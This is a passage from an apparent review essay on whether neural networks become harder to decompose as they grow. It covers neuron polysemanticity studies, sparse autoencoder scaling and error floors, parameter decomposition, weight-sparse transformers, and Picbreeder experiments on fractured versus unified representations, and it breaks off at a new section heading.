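These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann and colleagues. 高 reports that Cammarata's group could read over 99% of the last-layer neurons in a ConvNeXt, one of the designs on which the crowd workers did slightly worse. Better tools may explain some of the gap. The groups also looked at different layers, since Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from throughout each network. Their standards differed too, because the crowd workers had to predict what a unit would do, whereas a researcher who calls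 a neuron "easily interpretable" is making a judgement. Design alone can apparently take a layer from unreadable to readable, so comparisons between models that differ in both size and design call for caution.

### How a neuron gathers its meanings

Cammarata accepts that some neurons respond to more than one thing. He attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones, which lead to others in turn. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

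This account is hard to disprove with examples, because someone can connect almost any two concepts in a few freely chosen steps. 高 illustrates the account with a neuron whose concepts run from rapeseed flowers through yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. One sceptic, Chris Potts of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage.

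Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions, though. Under superposition, a network combines unrelated features in one neuron simply because they don't interfere, so retraining it from a different random start should produce new and arbitrary combinations. Under recursive generalization, a neuron starts with one job and expands from it, so its features should be related every time, and researchers should be able to see them being added during training. Cammarata says he has seen this growth wherever he has looked, including in the least interpretable neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 design.

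高 also tried to force InceptionV1 into superposition by cutting one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. 高 reports that all ten neurons were still interpretable, but each covered more. For example, a single "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

That counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads a network to pack features into them arbitrarily. But it is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because features in the toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied share dimensions only when they are rarely active, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Repeating the experiment on a layer that detects rare objects would be a fairer test.

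A neuron's current connections matter more than its history to someone who wants to remove it. If a neuron first responded to rapeseed flowers and later came to respond to dogs and broccoli as well, removing it may disrupt how the model processes all three, even if each addition made sense at the time.

### Ninety per cent of what?

In Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In preliminary audits, his group estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

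He cautions that these numbers depend on the layer, on what counts as "one thing", and above all on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. In his experience, including weak activations mostly adds related topics and seldom makes a neuron illegible. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in some small samples were free of arbitrary mixtures. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

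Counting poles instead of neurons understates polysemanticity. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles, but ablating the neuron removes both jobs. The remaining 2–4% of poles is also a large number in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so that share is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

The estimate therefore supports only the conclusion that most neurons in one large model are not arbitrary mixtures when they fire strongly. It does not show whether this changes with scale, because Cammarata has not published the same audit for a series of language models that differ only in size.

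### Can weak activations be ignored?

Much of this depends on whether weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested that directly in a follow-up study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

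Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly answers the problem that Zimmermann and colleagues found. People may be unable to explain a neuron's middling activations, but that matters less if the model's output barely depends on them.

A 2.9% rise in loss is still not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, it raises perplexity by about 6%. The loss is also averaged over a lot of text, so it can hide a serious decline in some rare ability. Since the entanglement claim is about damage to particular abilities, a small change in overall loss cannot rule it out.

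Tigges and colleagues then asked how many jobs each neuron has when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped activations that worked the same way into "modes", without relying on the topics of the texts. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had more than one, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that a few neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

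Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that any prediction could have repaired.
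- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least impressive of these because telling a passage about Colorado from a random passage is easy, much like the easiest version of the crowd workers' task. The simulation score is more informative because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model a description captures. By that measure, the descriptions miss about a quarter of the effect even for strong activations.

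### What a neuron contributes

All of these descriptions must account for neurons firing in many situations. Shone and Dunlap avoided some of this difficulty by asking what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read the additions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The J-lens estimates how a small change at a given layer would affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts.

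Their best example is a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John". The neuron has one simple job when judged by that contribution, even though its triggers make it look highly polysemantic. An automated description of when it fires does not mention "John". Some of the very low scores from 2023 may have arisen because they rated neurons by their triggers.

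Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less, for cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, depends on the accuracy of the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens's average, and they built an improved version that mostly discards those positions. Because the J-lens outputs words, it could also miss a contribution with no obvious counterpart in words.

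Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's contribution means the same thing throughout the model. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, in which case each layer would need to be interpreted separately and deeper models would take more work. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This should make deep models easier to interpret. It also means that many later layers can use a neuron's output, even if the neuron has only one job.

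### Following a computation through neurons

Descriptions of single neurons are most useful when a manageable number of neurons can explain something the model does. Arora and colleagues looked for such sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", where the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers".

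They ranked neurons by their influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. When they did the reverse and fixed only those 200 at their averages, the preference almost disappeared. (They counted a neuron again for each position in the sentence at which it mattered, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.)

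Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient than this, partly because they measured individual coordinates of the whole MLP's combined output rather than the activations of individual neurons. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

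That is strong evidence that single neurons can have a clear role in a computation. It is less clear how much this helps people understand the circuit. Hand-picking 23 of its 257 neurons leaves most of it unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They repeated the verb comparison on two sizes of Gemma 2 and reached the same conclusions, but they did not design the study to test whether larger models have larger circuits.

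### Neurons needed per token, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters

The broadest evidence on size is still inneratom-ai's count of the neurons needed per token, which used the 2.9% loss budget from Tigges and colleagues. Seventeen of the 23 models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of every MLP. All four dense families showed the pattern seen in Gemma 3, in which larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number of them.

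| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

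The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every model family. Design and training seem to matter about as much as size, since the smallest Granite model needed more neurons per token than an OLMo model with more than three times as many parameters.

Much of the rise in Gemma 3 comes from depth. The smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of active neurons needed per layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600, while the residual stream widens more than eightfold, from 640 to 5,376 dimensions. If active neurons were a good stand-in for active features, the crosstalk from one layer's additions would fall slightly as the model grows. That assumption is quite uncertain, and the stream also carries what all the earlier layers have added.

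The budget may also be slightly stricter for larger models. Their losses are lower, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase.

### The choice of text

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective only when researchers measure each neuron on the tokens that the router sends to it. Under that condition, a neuron's strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups, since a neuron's second job is less likely to show up when it is measured on a narrow range of tokens.

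inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. That model's sparsity figure does shrink under a different way of counting, however. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. If that expert counts too, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

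The same worry applies to the text researchers feed to a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to warn people about a model's behaviour in new situations, so neurons that seem to have one job on familiar documents are weak evidence. The post suggests testing models on gibberish, tokens known to make them behave strangely, system prompts, jailbreak prompts, and patterns they have to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell people more than they would learn by reading the prompt.

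This seems to me the kind of objection that only new experiments can settle, and the writing test only goes part of the way.

Researchers can use text written from a neuron's description to confirm the role they already know about, even far outside the original text collection, but not to discover a second role that nobody has thought to look for. If a neuron's second role appears only in malicious prompts, every test on ordinary text would miss it, even though that role matters most for safety work.

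### One job, many abilities

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one main job, removing a neuron could still damage unrelated abilities, because different abilities can depend on the same job. The E key on a keyboard has one job, but a typist without it could hardly write a sentence on any subject.

The "John" neuron adds a name that is useful for questions about both password cracking and the Bible, so ablating it to remove knowledge of hacking tools might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospels. In the Dallas circuit, one of the three neurons that Arora and colleagues grouped under "say Austin" has a description about words ending in "un", so it is presumably active in many contexts unrelated to Texas. Neurons that help a verb agree with its subject are useful for every topic the model can write about.

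This is reuse, like the single addition mechanism in Kumar and colleagues' ideal network, so the number of jobs per neuron is a poor guide to whether removals cause damage. The number matters more for interpreting a model, because someone who sees a one-job neuron fire can at least be fairly sure what it contributes.

For removing neurons, the share needed per token is more informative than the number, because it is the chance that a randomly picked neuron is needed for a given prediction. In Gemma 3, that chance falls from 38% in the smallest model to about 21% in the largest. If the neurons needed for two unrelated tokens were chosen independently at random, the tokens would have about 5,300 in common in the smallest model and about 62,000 in the largest, but the overlap would be a smaller share of each token's neurons in the largest model. The real overlap is probably greater, because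 some neurons are useful for almost all tokens.

By this rough measure, removing one neuron should disturb fewer unrelated predictions in a larger model than in a smaller one. A direct test of polysemanticity would apply one labelling method to every model size in a family. A labelling study planned by inneratom-ai would check the 90% figure, but labelling would not measure how much removing a neuron disturbs unrelated predictions.

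## Learned decompositions and what they leave out

A network may decompose more cleanly into parts other than its neurons. Since 2023, researchers have mostly looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a list of directions, but the list can leave out much of what the model does, and training the SAE again can produce a quite different list. If networks get harder to decompose as they grow, at least one of these problems should get worse with size.

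### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after some layer, as a vector *x*. It then rewrites *x* using a dictionary of *n* entries called latents, each of which has a direction *d*ᵢ of length 1:

1. The encoder computes an activation for every latent, *f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*), where *W* is a matrix and *b* and *c* are adjustable offsets. Because of the ReLU, most latents are off for any one token.
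2. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation: *x*′ = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

|*x* − *x*′|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that increases with the number and size of the latents' activations, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough latents could copy *x* perfectly without explaining anything about it. The loss doesn't depend on how the model later uses *x*, so an SAE can use latents to represent differences that don't affect the model's output and miss small ones that do.

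In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. The 4,096 latents they studied most closely were much easier to interpret than the neurons, whose median interpretability score was zero. They left open whether a model is really made of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description.

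### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Dictionaries grew quickly after that. In 2024, Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, though only about 12 million of them stayed in use. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% of those fell out of use. They replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

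"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" compared models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design and training setup, with the number of latents active per token (*k*) fixed at 32. Larger models needed more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. This is probably the best evidence from SAEs that the unexplained remainder grows with scale. But if a larger model has more features active at once, 32 latents will cover a smaller share of them, even if the features are perfectly separate.

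For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula in which one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and another part does not. With 32 active latents, the formula puts the unexplained variance at about 36% for a dictionary of 1 million latents and 30% for one of 16 million. As the dictionary grows further, the unexplained variance levels off at about 20%. Allowing 128 active latents lowers that limit only to about 18%.

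The error floor seems to reflect something systematic that SAEs miss, rather than random noise in the activations, which could be harmless. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others showing that a simple linear function of the original activations could predict much of the error.

Larger dictionaries also take more computation to train. For GPT-4's SAEs, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents required about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the computation per token grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, training would take about 45 times as much computation.

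### Reconstruction error as lost training

The share of variance explained says little about behaviour, so researchers also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check how much its predictions suffer. They have often reported the result as

1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activations set to zero − original loss)

By this measure, GPT-4's 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%. The score makes the SAE look better than it is because the denominator is the increase in loss from setting the whole residual stream to zero, which is very large. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 13 when its activations are set to zero. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of about 2.2 with the SAE, and a model with that loss may be much weaker than the original.

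Gao and colleagues preferred to measure what an SAE misses by how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as well as the original does with the SAE inserted. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and their figures show why it gives such a different impression. Their small language model finished training with a loss of 2.71. It had reached 2.94 after 12% of its training and 2.84 after 27%, so a 5% rise in loss was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training. Even the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues allowed when they switched off weak neurons would take this model to 2.79, a loss it passed between 27% and 82% of the way through training.

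These last small improvements in loss probably account for much of the difference between a capable model and a mediocre one, so a decomposition that fails to preserve them could miss the abilities that people most want to find or remove. One weakness of the measure is that comparisons between models assume developers trained them about equally efficiently. Few researchers report it, and none seem to have done so across a range of model sizes, which would show whether decomposition loses more as models grow.

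### One network, many dictionaries

A dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly without being the only reasonable one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical list of parts as one that is unique, complete, and made up of parts that cannot be divided into smaller ones. They found that SAEs do not produce such a list.

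Researchers already knew that latents split as dictionaries grow. In the one-layer model, a latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in a latent's coverage. A latent for words starting with S might stay off for "snake" because the latent for "snake" already includes that information.

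Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. Others duplicated what the smaller SAE already covered, and some of these resembled several of its latents at once.

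Latents can combine because of the penalty. Suppose objects have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe them all, and a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can hold nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. If blue and square have directions of length 1 at right angles, the combined latent lowers the penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ. Training can therefore favour a "blue square" latent over the simpler pair even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

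To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It described each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents as a combination of about four latents from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the experiment shows that many latents are partly combinations, but not that they are entirely combinations.

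Enlarging the dictionary had diminishing returns. Increasing its size from 768 to 98,304 latents, with roughly 35 to 44 active at a time, reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%.

The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that lacked good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests when trained on general text, but had them when trained on chat conversations. This is a problem for safety work because an investigator who finds no latent for a dangerous ability cannot conclude either that the model lacks the ability or that the ability is inseparable from everything else.

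### Plausible features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge where the latent was active.

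In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. This may be because text already consists of many rare, recurring items, and a random network largely preserves that structure. An SAE can then recover a latent for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing.

In the later layers of the trained models, latents were active on a wider variety of tokens, as latents for abstract concepts would be, while latents in the random networks still responded to one or a few tokens. The scores did not capture this difference.

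Random and trained networks were easier to tell apart at the smallest model sizes than at the largest. Scores also rose with model size in much the same way for both, possibly because larger SAEs have more specific latents. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that larger models are easier to interpret.

### Features that are not single directions

SAEs also assume that features are directions, which is one form of the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues break the hypothesis into two claims: that a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and that it represents a concept's intensity by the length of its vector. In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that networks represent *all* their features as directions, from a weak form, which says only that they represent some of them this way.

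The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis appears to be false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and three other language models place the numbers they add along a spiral. A small recurrent network kept track of positions in a sequence using concentric layers.

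The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to test because it allows for individual failures, and a success applies only to the feature tested. The result can also depend on which feature is chosen. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

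Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim must specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data for the test. For example, two models in their survey had linear representations of relations that come up often in text, such as a country and its capital, but researchers found none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. More training data might therefore make more relations linear, though the comparison doesn't test scale directly.

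A feature can be curved without being entangled with others. The circle that represents the days of the week lies in a plane, and if no other feature uses that plane, deleting it would remove only the representation of the days. An SAE can still describe the circle badly by covering it with dozens of latents that each respond to a short arc.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to large dictionaries. (A feature manifold is a feature that forms a curve, surface or similar shape.) Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and the error on each feature falls as 1/*n*^β when it has *n* latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its total number of latents, *N*. If β is smaller, the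 SAE reduces its loss most by covering common features ever more finely, and the number it discovers grows only as

*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents discover only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

This could make a well-organised network look increasingly hard to decompose, but it may not happen in practice. The low value of β came from hollow spheres, on which a feature always has the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the SAE used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. They also found few nearly parallel latents in a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, but left open whether the problem occurs in practice.

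### A failed tool or an inseparable network?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a careless analysis of brain scans seemed to show social emotions in a dead fish. The paper distinguishes two problems that bear on SAEs. An explanation is misspecified if even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, and non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

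The error floor in GPT-4 looks like misspecification, since a sum of a few directions may be the wrong form of description. The competing dictionaries for GPT-2 Small look more like non-identifiability, although they don't all fit equally well. Neither result shows that the network has no separable parts, and finding more than one way to divide a network doesn't make it indivisible.

A network is *not decomposable* only if it can't be broken into any reasonable kind of part, and a failed SAE rules out only one kind, found by one training method. A good decomposition into another kind of part would show that the network is decomposable. Researchers have since tried other kinds of parts, and have tried changing the network itself so that its parts are easier to find.

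### Decomposing the weights

SAEs decompose a network's activations, while parameter decomposition splits the weights that compute them. Bushnaq and colleagues, many of them at Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input activations and produces output along another direction. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

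A separate network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token. Training then pushes the pieces to meet several conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for each token.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.
- Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

The last condition guards against decompositions that appear to succeed only because their pieces cancel each other out. Removing two such pieces together has no effect, but removing either one alone does. The method therefore searches during training for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

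Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to their four-layer model of 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 had any effect, fewer than the 12,288 neurons in the model's MLPs alone. Processing a token took 205 pieces on average. The pieces split less than the entries in comparable activation-based dictionaries, many had recognisable roles, and some in the attention layers spanned several heads. The researchers also rewrote pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

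The fit is still poor. With all the pieces, the loss matched that of a model given 82% of the original training, but with only the pieces needed for each token, it matched that of a model given between 8% and 12%. The lower range is close to the figure for GPT-4's SAE, although this method replaced nearly all of a much smaller model, while the SAE replaced activations at one layer.

Results were worse on the harshest test, which searched for damaging removals among the supposedly unneeded pieces. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original (0 means identical). After 160 steps, it was 25. The count of 205 therefore leaves out pieces that matter at least in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such attacks is desirable, but this much sensitivity makes it risky to treat the pieces as independent. In some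 of their decompositions, a piece also did two unrelated jobs, one when its input was positive and another when it was negative, much as some neurons do.

All of this comes from one small model, so there is no trend with size yet.

### Training a network to come apart

Developers could instead train models whose parts are separate from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, and gave up. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts better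 when the neuron has two meanings, even though no features overlap.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

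They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At the same overall loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. Fixing everything outside the circuits at its average activation preserved performance on the tasks, while removing only the circuits severely damaged performance.

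These circuits are not completely isolated. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections presumably serve other purposes. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several components that also did other work, though much less than in dense models.

The researchers could still use a circuit to predict a mistake. One sparse model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. Long lists did make the model close its brackets wrongly, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Sparse models may therefore reveal something about how dense ones work, at least on simple tasks.

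The trend with size is somewhat encouraging. When the researchers widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted text better and its circuits got smaller. Making a model of fixed size sparser also gave smaller circuits, but worse predictions. Kong and colleagues' experiments with extra neurons also suggest that widening helps.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model. Dense training may mix mechanisms largely because sharing takes less computation, in which case entanglement is partly a tradeoff that developers accept for efficiency.

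*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models one at a time, which is not true of dense models such as Pythia-70M. Neither study shows that the same would hold for complicated abilities. Gao and colleagues think more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, and closing quotation marks is too easy a task to show whether they do.

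## Fractured and entangled mechanisms

A network could be badly organised even if each of its parts had a single interpretable function, because several parts might perform the same function in different contexts. Counting how many functions each neuron or dictionary latent has would not reveal this duplication. Kumar and colleagues are concerned with this kind of disorder in how a whole network arranges its mechanisms.

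Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to *fracture* concepts in this way and *entangle* the resulting mechanisms with unrelated ones. In their example of entanglement, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background.

The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which a network has a single mechanism for each capability ("unified") and keeps independent capabilities separate ("factored"). Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real networks may never fully reach.

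### Telling fracture from entanglement

A network can have either fault without the other. Suppose it has to draw two eyes at the same height, one on each side of the line *x* = 0. Let *g*(*u*, *v*) be 1 when *u* and *v* are both close to zero, and 0 otherwise. A unified network could compute

eyes = *g*(|*x*| − *a*, *y* − *b*)

while a fractured one computes

eyes = *g*(*x* − *a*₁, *y* − *b*₁) + *g*(*x* + *a*₂, *y* − *b*₂)

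If training gives *a*₁ and *a*₂ the value *a*, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the value *b*, the two networks draw identical eyes. But increasing *a* in the unified network moves both eyes outwards, while increasing *a*₁ in the fractured network moves only the right eye. The fractured network's face is symmetrical only because two separate sets of numbers happen to match. The fractured network isn't entangled, because each number affects only one eye. If *a* also controlled the width of the mouth, the unified network would be entangled.

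Nobody can detect either fault from the finished drawing. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states formally that two representations can be equivalent on everything an observer sees and still behave differently after an intervention. A fair test therefore needs two networks with the same outputs and a way to change their internal representations.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

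Kumar and colleagues found such a pair with the help of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation of mutated offspring. Other visitors could carry on from any published picture. A small network generated each picture, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the network's weights and occasionally added neurons and connections. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting.

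These networks generate an image one pixel at a time. They take the pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant as inputs, and output its hue, saturation and brightness. The full image shows everything the network does, and a plot of one neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything that neuron does. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

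The comparison went as follows:

1. Kumar and colleagues took the evolved network that draws a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that simply copy a value forward.
2. They made a second network with the same layout and random weights.
3. They trained the second network by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the skull at all 65,536 pixels.
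4. They drew a picture of every neuron in both networks, then varied single weights and watched how the skull changed.

The two networks produce nearly identical skulls, but their neurons show very different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its neurons show a pattern that isn't in an earlier layer. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output seems to represent this symmetry. Its neurons show irregular patchworks whose fine detail bears little resemblance to a skull.

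The two networks differ just as sharply when single weights are varied. One weight in the evolved network changes how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Varying weights in the trained network distorts the whole picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best and also published the complete set.

The same pattern appears with a butterfly and an apple. The apple is the clearest case of entanglement. In the evolved network, changing one weight only swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained network, the weights that change the apple's size also change its stem, and the stem's colour shifts with the background.

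Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations of the skull's ancestry, long before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent instead trained the network on the finished image from the start. A language model is similarly trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

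Gradient descent may not be the cause of fractured and entangled representations. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the networks that originally produced the images, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target is part of the problem.

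### How much one skull can show

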